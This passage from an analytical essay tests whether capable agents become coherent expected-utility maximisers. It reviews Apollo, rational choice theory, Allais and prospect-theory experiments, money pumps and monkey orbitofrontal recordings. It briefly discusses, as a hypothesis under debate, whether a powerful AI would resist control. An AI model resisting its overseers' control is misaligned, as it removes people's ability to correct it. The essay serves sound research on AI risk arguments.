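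The Moon landing still required planning. Nobody could copy one from their ancestors, so somebody had to combine the inherited techniques in a new way and predict whether the combination would work. Chimpanzees could not have done this even with access to everything in NASA's library. On Henrich's account, then, Yudkowsky's inference supports only the smaller conclusion that planning is one of several things such achievements require. This isn't especially reassuring about AI, because a system trained on human writing receives much of the inheritance at once and might need to add only a modest amount of planning. But Apollo was supposed to help show how much planning such a system would add, and towards what goals, and that question remains open.

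Suppose instead that the agent was NASA itself. It pursued a definite outcome, a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s, with enormous resources and skill. When its budget shrank, it cancelled three planned landings in 1970. It could lobby for money, but it didn't try to seize any. Yudkowsky could reply that NASA had no chance of defeating the government and that its staff cared about much besides the Moon. Both points are true, and neither would necessarily apply to a superintelligence. Still, on this reading the best-known example of successful planning is an agent that accepted cuts, so it is hardly evidence that successful planners resist control.

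### The rational choice controversy

Political scientists had a similar argument in the 1990s. Rational choice theory explains politics by assuming that voters, politicians and officials pursue their aims as effectively as they can. In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro reviewed its applications to subjects such as voting, collective action and legislatures. They found few novel predictions that had survived a serious test. They argued that researchers had too often built a model to fit known facts, left its predictions vague, or looked only for cases that agreed with it.

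The hardest case was voter turnout. On the simplest version of the theory, a person votes only if

*p* × *B* − *C* > 0,

where *p* is the probability that her vote decides the election, *B* is what she gains if her side wins, and *C* is the cost of voting. If *p* is one in ten million and *B* is worth £10,000 to her, the expected benefit is a tenth of a penny. Almost nobody should bother, yet millions do. In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term *D* for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen, so that she votes if *p* × *B* − *C* + *D* > 0. This fits the facts, and many people do feel such a duty. But if nothing except turnout is used to measure *D*, some value of it will fit any level of turnout.

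The theory is better at predicting changes in behavior. It predicts that turnout will rise when an election is close or voting becomes easier, and some defenders argued that this was the right test. The window tax is a similar success, since the theory predicts little about how many windows people want but a good deal about what they will do when the tenth becomes expensive. A qualitative account of purposeful people makes these predictions too. *Reasoning about agents* uses such an account to derive free-riding, in which people leave others to provide a shared benefit, and then adds a concern for fairness to explain why some people contribute anyway.

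Several defenders replied to Green and Shapiro in *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996), edited by Jeffrey Friedman. Dennis Chong complained that the critics had no rival theory with a better record, much as dxu later complained about Ngo. John Ferejohn and Debra Satz defended the search for a single theory that covers many subjects, since unifying explanations are a normal aim of science. Both replies have some force, because it is reasonable to keep using an imperfect theory when nothing better is available, and a unified theory may suggest research that separate ones would not. But neither reply provides the missing predictions, and using a theory to guide research requires much less confidence in it than using it to forecast a catastrophe.

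Satz and Ferejohn argued in 1994 that rational choice explanations work best where circumstances tightly constrain what people can do. A firm in a competitive market has to keep its costs down or close, whatever its managers are like, while a shopper can follow her whims. On their view, the explanation depends more on the structure around the agent than on the agent's psychology, and the results with zero-intelligence traders suggest the same. The strong claim concerns an AI so powerful that competitors, laws and owners can no longer constrain it, so the successes of rational choice explanations that depend on such constraints are poor evidence about how it would behave.

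### What the coarse evidence rules out

The Moon landing all but rules out the view that people do not plan, and the bunching of window numbers under the window tax all but rules out random choice. This evidence does little to distinguish between the hypotheses that people actually disagree about. People could avoid the tax and reach the Moon if they approximated expected utility maximisers, if they had incomplete preferences and compared a few options at a time, or if they planned a little and relied on their culture for the rest. An efficient market is even weaker evidence, since it barely distinguishes any of these from traders who bid at random but never at a loss. To support the maximiser hypothesis, Yudkowsky would need to compare agents of different ability and show that the more capable ones are also more coherent and more single-minded about outcomes.

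## What controlled experiments on human choice show

Experiments on choice can supply part of that comparison because they measure how coherent individual people are. An experimenter offers someone several choices, usually between gambles for money. Some combinations of answers are consistent with expected utility theory, and others violate it. The violations are fine-grained evidence because rival theories predict that people will often commit them.

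### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test in 1953. In its usual modern form, a person makes two choices. The first is between:

- A: 1 million for certain
- B: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

The second is between:

- C: an 11 per cent chance of 1 million, and otherwise nothing
- D: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, and otherwise nothing

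Many people choose A and then D. They see no reason to risk a certain million. But when they will probably win nothing either way, a 10 per cent chance of winning looks much the same as an 11 per cent chance, so they choose the larger prize.

No utility function fits both choices. Set the utility of nothing at zero. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.89 u(1m), and therefore 0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m).

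Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10 u(5m) > 0.11 u(1m).

The two conditions contradict each other no matter how much the person dislikes risk. Choosing A and C, or B and D, would have been consistent.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility theory against Allais, restated the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets to show why people's choices violate the theory.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
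|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so the independence axiom requires the chooser to ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so under the axiom anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Savage at first preferred A and D. After drawing up the table, he decided that he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. Allais thought the original choices were not a mistake, because it is reasonable to value certainty.

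A defender of expected utility can accommodate Allais by redescribing the outcomes, as with the dinner guest who worried about looking greedy. Suppose 1 million is worth 1 and 5 million is worth 1.2, so that the theory recommends B and D. Suppose also that drawing ticket 1 under B is worse than winning nothing in the other gambles, because the chooser gave up a certain million. If that regret lowers the value of the outcome by more than 1, A becomes better than B, and choosing A and D is consistent with the theory. This requires her to mind the regret more than she would have enjoyed the million, which may be true of some people, but the theory did not predict it.

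### Prospect theory

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a set of choice problems and a theory to explain people's answers. In their version of the Allais problem, 82 per cent of people preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400.

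Prospect theory changes expected utility theory in two main ways. People value gains and losses measured from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. People also replace each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. In a standard example from the blog Data Colada, people will pay more than $1 for a 1 per cent chance of winning $100 and more than $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $100.

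Decision weights can produce the Allais pattern. Suppose the values are still 1 and 1.2, and a person gives a weight of 0.19 to a 10 per cent chance, 0.20 to an 11 per cent chance, 0.75 to an 89 per cent chance and 1 to certainty. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.19 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.978, so she takes A. C is worth 0.20 and D is worth 0.19 × 1.2 = 0.228, so she takes D. The pattern appears because her weights for 11 and 89 per cent add up to 0.95, which is less than the weight she gives certainty.

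Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, unlike many well-known findings in psychology. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the original 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Kahneman and Tversky had tested at most 141 people on any problem. When the data were pooled across countries, 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems matched the 1979 results. The exception was the comparison testing whether people who avoid risk when they stand to gain will seek it when they stand to lose. However, 77 per cent of the country-level results were weaker than the originals.

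Expected utility could account for about 44 per cent of the pairs of answers, and prospect theory for 91 per cent. Part of that gap arises because prospect theory allows every pair of answers that expected utility allows, and others too. In the Allais problem a person can answer in four ways, of which expected utility permits two and prospect theory three. If the other pairs of questions are alike in this respect, people choosing at random would fit expected utility half the time and prospect theory three-quarters of the time. Selten's correction subtracts these chance rates, giving scores of about −0.06 for expected utility and 0.16 for prospect theory. Prospect theory still does better, though by less than the raw figures suggest, and expected utility does slightly worse than it would if people chose at random.

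Kahneman and Tversky chose these pairs because they expected people to violate the theory on them. That last result therefore shows that people can violate the theory, but it provides little evidence of how often they do so in everyday choices.

### When the Allais pattern weakens or reverses

How often people violate the theory depends heavily on the gambles. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. People show it most reliably when the prizes are very large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter describes each option as a single list of probabilities.

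The collected experiments differ in their prizes, in how they present the gambles, and in how gamble B differs from gamble A. In 1989 John Conlisk gave one group the standard Allais problem with imaginary millions, and another group the same gambles broken into three steps. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller compared imaginary millions with real prizes of up to about $28. Chris Starmer in 1992, and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues in 2016, used small real prizes and changed how B differs from A. In Allais's version, moving from A to B lowers the chance of the middle prize by 11 percentage points, and raises the chance of the top prize by ten points and the chance of nothing by one. In Starmer's version, the move raises the chances of the top prize and of nothing by ten points each. In the version by Baillon and colleagues shown here, it raises them by 20 and 25 points respectively.

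| Experiment | Fits expected utility | Allais pattern (A and D) | Reverse pattern (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, imaginary millions | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, same gambles in three steps | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, laboratory, imaginary millions | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, laboratory, small real prizes | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Starmer, more even split | 63.7% | 8.9% | 27.4% |
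| Baillon and colleagues, more even split | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Blavatskyy and colleagues regard a theory that fits nine people in ten as remarkably successful, and they object that researchers cite even experiments with that result as evidence for the paradox. But the small-prize version is an easy test. With a top prize of $28, the middle prize is about $5.60, and B is worth about $7.80 on average, with only a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Only a very cautious person would take the sure $5.60. Someone could pass the test without ever weighing utilities, just by noticing that B and D are the better bets and choosing both.

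The reversals also count against expected utility theory. Choosing B with C violates it just as choosing A with D does, and more than half the people in the last row chose B with C. But the reversals are mainly a problem for prospect theory and other theories that economists built to explain the original pattern. They suggest that people respond to features of the particular problem, such as how similar two probabilities look, which a theory with one fixed set of weights can fail to capture.

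The effect of real money is hard to separate from the effect of large sums, because no laboratory can pay out millions. Across all the experiments, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse when the prizes were imaginary, while the reverse was slightly more common when they were real. But the real prizes were small, and the experiments that used them often split the probabilities differently. Describing the options as single lists of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raised the chance of the Allais pattern by 13.5 percentage points on average, after adjusting for the other features. A fixed taste for certainty doesn't easily explain this, since the chances and prizes are the same however they are described.

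### Careless choices that look like a paradox

People often answer the same question differently when they see it twice, and this noise can look like a systematic violation. The problem is clearest in Allais's other test, the common ratio effect. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, then between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. An expected utility maximiser who takes the sure 3,000 must also take the 25 per cent chance of 3,000, but many people switch to the chance of 4,000.

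Suppose someone values 3,000 at 0.9 and 4,000 at 1. In the first pair, a certain 3,000 is worth 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10 more to her than an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. In the second, a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 is worth 0.225 − 0.20 = 0.025 more than a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. If she errs at random, and more often when the difference is smaller, she might choose the better option 75 per cent of the time in the first pair and only 56 per cent in the second. She would then show the paradoxical pattern, choosing 3,000 in the first pair and 4,000 in the second, about 33 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.44), and the reverse pattern about 14 per cent (0.25 × 0.56). An experimenter would see a strong paradox even though her underlying preferences obey expected utility theory.

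In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by asking people how much money they would accept in place of a gamble. They found no systematic common ratio effect, which seemed to overturn decades of results. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that this method is biased too, because under some common assumptions about noise, almost any set of average valuations is compatible with expected utility. They also question the assumption, used in the example above, that noise adds a random error to the total value of each gamble. If noise instead affects how much a person values each prize, dividing all the chances by four leaves her choices unchanged, and the ordinary test is fair.

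They propose a stricter test, which counts a violation only if the majority choice changes between the two pairs. In the example, 75 and 56 per cent are both majorities for the smaller prize, so the careless maximiser passes. An earlier survey had found results consistent with the common ratio effect in 78 per cent of 143 experimental studies. On the stricter test, the figure falls to 41 per cent, with 7 per cent showing the reverse effect. Noise may therefore explain a good deal of the older evidence, but it can't easily explain a large part of it.

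The same test found the effect in only 10 per cent of the problems that McGranaghan and colleagues used, and the opposite effect in another 10 per cent. Their problems covered a much wider range of prizes and probabilities than traditional problems do. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that arbitrary gambles often create no tension between safety and a larger prize, even for someone who follows prospect theory. Nobody knows the natural mixture of gambles, so no single percentage describes how often people violate expected utility.

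### Consistency across many choices

Economists have also used the budget test, which Beatty and Crawford applied to Spanish households, in experiments where each person spends dozens of budgets. This test doesn't depend on hand-picked pairs. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of Dutch adults divided points between a blue and a red account in 25 rounds. In each round the computer drew a new budget line, which set how many points in one account a person had to give up for a point in the other. One of the two accounts, chosen by chance, would pay.

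The usual score for consistency is the largest share of each budget that we can count without the choices contradicting each other. The household in the bread-and-coffee example had £12 a week and could each week have bought the other week's shopping for £9. If we count just under £9 of each budget, the household could not have afforded the other week's shopping in either week, and the contradiction disappears. Its score is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, which means that its inconsistency may have wasted as much as a quarter of its money. A perfectly consistent household scores 1.

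Scores in the Dutch sample varied greatly, both between social groups and within them. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, and the association remained after controlling for several other explanations. Consistent people may accumulate more because they make better financial decisions, but the experiment could not rule out that some other trait, such as a habit of filling in forms carefully, increases both consistency and wealth.

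Consistency with *some* utility function is a weaker requirement than consistency with expected utility. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, developed a way to measure consistency with expected utility without assuming any particular shape for the utility function. They applied it to existing experiments with two accounts, but such data are a weak test of expected utility. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, simulated people who chose at random except that they never took an obviously inferior option. More than 80 per cent of these simulated people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two accounts, compared with just over 20 per cent with three.

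They therefore ran the experiment with three accounts. The subjects were 168 undergraduates in California, who each made 50 choices. Every account had a one-in-three chance of paying, so nobody should buy more tokens in a more expensive account than in a cheaper one. Swapping the two quantities would give the same chances of the same prizes for less money. Economists call the rule against such choices dominance.

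| | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

The average score was 0.875 for utility functions that respect dominance and 0.852 for expected utility. Most of the students' departure from expected utility therefore came from contradicting themselves or wasting money, and requiring expected utility as well lowered their scores only a little further. This was true of 85 per cent of the students individually. Researchers had spent seventy years on the independence axiom, which Allais attacked, while the more basic axioms were failing more badly. The modern form of prospect theory and the other main alternatives to expected utility keep those basic axioms, so they can't explain the failures either.

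This result gives expected utility some support. On budgets drawn at random, the theory does almost as well as its more flexible rivals, and the remaining deviations from it could be error. But the result also weakens the claim that success requires coherence, because the subjects were students at two selective universities, and none of them made 50 choices that fitted the theory exactly.

A money pump usually needs a cycle of at least three preferences, like the tea drinker's. Every student who contradicted herself in such a cycle also did so directly, by choosing one bundle over another and later choosing the second over the first. No complete set of preferences fits such choices, even a cyclic one. The students may have made errors, or they may have had gaps in their preferences, like Thornley's egg owner, and settled each choice however seemed reasonable at the time.

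Even the students whose choices came close to fitting the theory may not have been maximising anything. One always bought roughly equal numbers of all three tokens, which fits a maximiser with an unlimited dislike of risk. Another put nearly everything into the cheapest token, which fits a maximiser who is indifferent to risk. A third spent about the same amount of money on each token, which fits a particular curved utility function. But a person could also follow each of these rules quickly, without considering any probabilities.

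### Comparing theories on thousands of gambles

A theory of choice can fail because its basic idea is wrong or because researchers chose the wrong curve for its utility function. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) separates these two causes by using neural networks to search for the best possible version of each theory. The data came from the largest experiment on risky choice up to that time, with thousands of different pairs of gambles. For expected utility, the utility function could take whatever shape best predicted people's choices, but the network had to multiply utilities by the stated probabilities and add the results.

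The best version of expected utility theory predicted choices less accurately than the best version of prospect theory. Both did worse than models in which a gamble's value could depend on the gamble offered with it. The most successful model that people could still interpret combined two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that varied between pairs of gambles, as if people treated some problems almost as the textbook recommends and others much more crudely.

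This is some of the best evidence for H2, the hypothesis that people plan with preferences that depend on the context. The experimenters didn't choose the gambles to make a theory fail, and they gave expected utility every chance to fit. However, their main test was prediction, and a model can predict better by describing people's mistakes. A program that predicts club chess players' moves has to predict their blunders too, but those blunders don't show that the players weren't trying to win.

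### Confusion or preference

Yudkowsky's case depends heavily on whether these violations are mistakes. If people violate the theory because the calculations are hard, more capable agents should violate it less. But if they do so because they care about certainty or losses, greater ability need not reduce the violations.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) found evidence for the first explanation. He asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, and "mirrors" of those lotteries, such as 10 per cent of $25, paid for certain. This mirror is worth exactly $2.50, and attitudes to risk or probability should not affect its value. But people valued the mirrors too highly when the percentage was small and too low when it was large, much as they did the lotteries. They also showed what looked like loss aversion when they could not lose. People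 with the strongest anomalies for mirrors tended to have the strongest anomalies for lotteries.

Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, re-analysed Oprea's data and found that three-quarters of the subjects had made errors on the comprehension questions. These subjects accounted for the similar valuations of lotteries and mirrors. They also chose obviously inferior options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly. Oprea replied that some of the criticisms refute claims he never made, and that he had argued only that complexity influences how people value lotteries.

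That modest claim seems safe, and the effect of describing the Allais gambles in stages also supports it. The stronger reading, that risk has little to do with the anomalies, relies on answers from people who may have mistaken a mirror for a lottery. The mirror results alone wouldn't establish it either. Someone who misjudges 10 per cent of a certain sum may also misjudge a 10 per cent chance, and prospect theory would still describe how she chooses between gambles. It remains unclear how much of the pattern would survive in people who understood every question. Anyone reasoning about agents more capable than us should be interested in that group.

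### What inconsistency costs, and whether people correct it

Experimenters have tried the money pump on people, using a common inconsistency called preference reversal. Many people choose a high chance of a small prize over a low chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the low chance when asked to price them.

Suppose a woman prices a bet she is unlikely to win at $6 and a bet she is likely to win at $4, yet would choose the likely bet if offered both. A trader sells her the unlikely bet for $6, swaps it for the likely one, which she prefers, and buys that back for $4. She now has no bet and $2 less. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported an experiment in which they made trades like these with people who showed such reversals between price and choice. Most of the reversals disappeared after a few rounds of losses.

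This supports Katja Grace's argument that losses push agents towards coherence. It also shows how much the effect depends on circumstances, since the victims faced the same trader several times in quick succession, with two simple bets and an obvious loss each time. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed the wider research literature and reported little evidence that people who violate coherence rules suffer for it outside experiments. The link with wealth in the Dutch sample is evidence to the contrary, but it doesn't show that incoherence made anyone poorer.

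The lesson also transfers imperfectly from one kind of choice to another. In an experiment by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren, 54 people answered the Allais problem before and after a session in which a trader exploited inconsistent choices. The share whose answers fitted expected utility rose from 25.9 to 48.1 per cent. In a "cheap talk" version without real trades, the share among 61 people rose from 32.8 to 54.1 per cent. If losing money had caused the change, the real trades should have had a clearly larger effect. About half the answers would fit the theory if people chose at random, so both groups moved from well below chance to roughly chance as their attraction to one particular violation weakened.

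Repetition without losses or advice seems to have even less effect. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and colleagues, 54 people faced the same version of the Allais problem four times, with small real prizes, and 83.3 per cent gave consistent answers every time.

Experimenters can also investigate whether a violation is a mistake by asking the person who made it. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people an Allais problem, showed them Savage's argument and Allais's argument, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom did so again. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favourable to the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Their subjects first decided which of several axioms they wanted their choices to follow, with money depending on the decision. They then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters pointed out any choices that conflicted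 with those axioms. Many people had wanted to follow the axioms, and many of them revised their choices to do so.

Slovic and Tversky's subjects read a case for each side, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's saw that they had broken a rule they had already accepted. People dislike contradicting themselves, and the second procedure makes the contradiction hard to miss. But its subjects were free to give up the rule instead of the choice, so it would be unfair to dismiss their revisions as politeness.

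Reflection can remove a contradiction without determining what replaces it. Savage kept A and changed D to C, but he would have satisfied the theorem equally well by keeping D and changing A to B. One of these pairs of choices is much more cautious than the other, and the axioms don't determine which he should have adopted.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, people try to do roughly what expected utility theory recommends, and they fall short because their attention and arithmetic are limited. The theory fits their choices well when the problem is easy to follow. People come closer to it when the options are described more clearly or when they have experienced losses, and many correct their choices when they see that those choices conflict with the theory. On this reading, a more capable agent would follow the theory more closely than people do.

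On the other reading, people choose using a collection of methods, such as avoiding any option that might pay nothing, comparing whichever numbers differ most, or dividing money evenly. These methods agree with expected utility in easy cases because nearly every sensible method does. In harder cases people make systematic errors, whose direction depends on the wording and the size of the prizes. Teaching people an axiom gives them one more method, which they use when someone draws their attention to it.

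Many of the results in this section are about equally probable whether people approximate the theory or use a collection of methods. The predictions of these two readings differ most for skilled people facing hard problems. If people approximate the theory, more able people should follow it more closely even on gambles designed to tempt them away from it, but if people use a collection of methods, ability might help mainly with the easy gambles.

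Huck and Müller's experiment offers a small test, because they gave the same gambles to students in a laboratory and to a broad sample of the Dutch population. With small real prizes, 91.9 per cent of the students and 74.4 per cent of the broad sample were consistent. With imaginary millions, where the temptation is greater, the figures were 64.3 and 50.6 per cent. The students were more consistent in both cases, which favours the first reading, although students differ from the public in age and in much else. Blavatskyy and colleagues compared all their experiments and found that using students made no clear difference to how often either type of violation occurred.

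The model comparison by Peterson and colleagues favours the second reading, since slips around a single utility function would not make the value of a gamble depend so systematically on the other gamble on offer. The revisions that participants made in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment favour the first. Someone who began by thinking H1 and H2 equally likely might reasonably come to favour H2 as a description of how people choose unaided, while thinking that reflection moves people's choices some way towards H1.

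The experiments provide almost no evidence about the later steps of the strong claim, because the experimenter decides what the outcomes are. Every subject chooses between sums of money, so a perfectly coherent subject has shown only that she is consistent about money. To test whether coherent people are also more single-minded about results, someone would have to offer subjects more money for breaking a promise and see whether those with the highest consistency scores were the most willing to accept.

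## What brains, animals and bacteria show

The Californian student who spent about the same amount on each of the three accounts could have been maximising or following a habit. If one account suddenly became much less likely to pay, a maximiser would move money out of it, while someone following a habit might not. The strong claim is about situations like this, because it predicts what an AI will do in conditions unlike any that produced it. That prediction depends on the agent's internal structure, which choices alone often don't reveal.

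Biologists can sometimes observe the processes that produce an organism's behavior, for example by recording from a monkey's brain cells while it chooses or by measuring reaction rates in a bacterium. They can also study organisms with no brain, where any resemblance to expected utility maximization must come from something other than planning.

### Brain cells that follow the value of juice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported what looked like a scale of utility in the brains of monkeys. The monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts, and their choices showed the relative value of the juices to them. If a monkey is offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice and chooses each equally often, one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it.

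The recordings came from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis describes three groups of cells there. Some follow the value of one of the juices on offer, some the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and some only which juice it chooses. A cell in the second group would respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple, regardless of where the juices appeared or how the monkey had to move.

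A maximiser's value for an option shouldn't depend on what else is on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) reported in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* that the cells met this condition too.

This evidence was all correlational. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) added that damage to the same areas disrupts economic decisions, and thought the two facts together strongly suggested that choices depend on these signals. But damage can disrupt a choice in many ways. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues ran a more precise test, in which they changed monkeys' choices by passing small electric currents through the region.

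The test relied on the way value cells adjust to the range of amounts on offer. Suppose a cell can fire at most 20 extra times a second. If the largest offer of grape juice is worth 10, each extra firing of a grape cell stands for 0.5. If the largest offer of apple juice is worth 4, each extra firing of an apple cell stands for 0.2. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) found that changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so the rest of the circuit must correct for the adjustment.

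A weak current that adds two firings a second to every value cell should therefore add 1.0 to the value of the grape juice and only 0.4 to the apple juice, so the monkey should choose grape more often. Over 96 sessions with two monkeys, the shift in choices did depend on the difference between the two ranges, with a correlation of at least 0.34. Stronger currents made the choices more erratic. This is fine-grained evidence, because knowing only that the region is involved in choice would not let anyone predict which juice the monkeys would choose more often.

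Padoa-Schioppa told his university's news service, WashU Medicine, that the same circuit probably operates when people decide which career to follow or whom to marry. This is a large extrapolation from an experiment in which two monkeys chose between juices.

Results from rodents are less consistent. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not change rats' choices, and earlier work had found the same for the outer part. But *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports that switching off the outer part disrupted choices in mice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) reports that rats needed both a part of the orbitofrontal cortex and an area deeper in the brain to make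 such choices.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) offer one possible reconciliation in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*. They point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have directly experienced, and they ask whether its main function is to make predictions. Recordings from rats in a more complicated task suggest instead that the value signals are used for learning in another part of the brain and don't themselves drive the choice.

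### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that a brain can work out values when it needs to, but doubt that brains usually choose this way. Valuable things also attract attention, cause arousal and produce more vigorous movements, so a cell that tracks any of these will appear to track value. Most orbitofrontal cells show no relationship with value. In one early experiment, cells responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a value signal should be an input to one. They say that most findings are of this kind, though they acknowledge that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found more stable responses.

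Bee swarms are a warning against assuming that a system computes value because its signals correlate with value. A swarm looking for a new home sends out scouts to compare sites that differ in about twenty ways that matter. Each scout checks three or four of these, badly, and signals its impression to the others. Scouts recruit supporters for competing sites until one site wins. Their signals correlate with the value of the sites, but no bee computes that value.

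Their alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions yield one, two, three and three drops of juice. Such an algorithm makes an action more likely after a better result than expected and less likely after a worse one. It may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always takes the third action, which is optimal, but its weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

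Some of the evidence for this comes from an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which people learnt which of two options gave rewards more often, and separately which of two others gave punishments less often. They then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing one, although it could only hurt them. They seem to have learnt that it was the right answer in its own pair, rather than learning its value. Valuing each option relative to its usual alternative would also explain this choice, but such values would not be the fixed utilities that the theory needs.

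The two sides want different evidence. Padoa-Schioppa's group looks for cells whose activity follows value, and for changes in choice when researchers interfere with those cells. Hayden and Niv want signs that the signal behaves like a quantity. If two pictures each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice, showing them together for the first time should produce the same response as showing one picture that signals 0.2. The total amount of juice is the same, so diminishing returns could not explain a different response. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

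They would also like the signal to stay the same when an experimenter changes a preference without changing the thing's value, for example by mere exposure, but they report that activity in the region does change in such cases. This second test is less clean, as they partly recognise, because nobody can measure value except through choice, so a defender can always say that the exposure raised the value. The stimulation experiment passes neither test, but it shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since it isn't obvious why an attention signal would depend in just the right way on the range of juice on offer.

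*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) suggests why such disagreements last. A hypothesis about what a brain region computes also determines which recordings are relevant, because the animal must have been doing something that requires that computation when they were made. The theory of value grew out of research on taste, after researchers found that the cells responded differently once an animal had eaten its fill of a particular food.

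### A defence that gives up expected utility

Sripada (2026) gives the fullest recent reply in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, arguing that even the algorithms Hayden and Niv favour need a scale of value while they are learning. In the example with four actions, the algorithm has to add up the drops of juice and calculate how far to adjust each weight, even if the total plays no part in the final choice. Sripada also argues that people use value to choose which mental shortcut to apply, though the shortcut itself may not use it.

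This makes his view harder to refute, because value might now appear at the time of choice, during learning, or in the choice between methods. Sripada recognises this danger and replies that each of these is a separate mechanism that experiments could rule out. He describes the evidence as contested.

Sripada's reply also makes a large concession, that some patterns of choice are "a decisive problem for standard EU theory". For example, employers may be evenly split between candidate A, who has a good personality, and candidate B, who works hard. If a third candidate very like A then applies, support for B stays at about half, while A's support falls to about a quarter. Sripada thinks such effects are no problem for value as a mechanism. In his account, attention moves between personality and hard work, and evidence for each candidate builds up until one reaches a threshold. When attention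 is on personality, A and the newcomer each win some of the time.

So a brain could contain a real scale of value and still choose inconsistently. Even if Padoa-Schioppa is right about the monkeys, his results are mainly evidence against H3, the hypothesis that agents do not plan, and against theories in which values play no part in choice. They are much weaker evidence for maximisers over looser planners, because Sripada's mechanism fits looser planners at least as well.

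### Whether natural selection produces rational choice

In 2007, Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer gave two reasons why a well-adapted animal might choose badly in a laboratory. They were considering the argument that we might expect evolution to have made animals coherent, because those that waste food and effort leave fewer offspring.

First, selection acts on rules, and it tests them only in the places where the animal's ancestors lived. Several rules may work equally well there but perform very differently somewhere new. Their example is the matching law, animals' tendency to divide their effort between food sources in proportion to how much each has provided.

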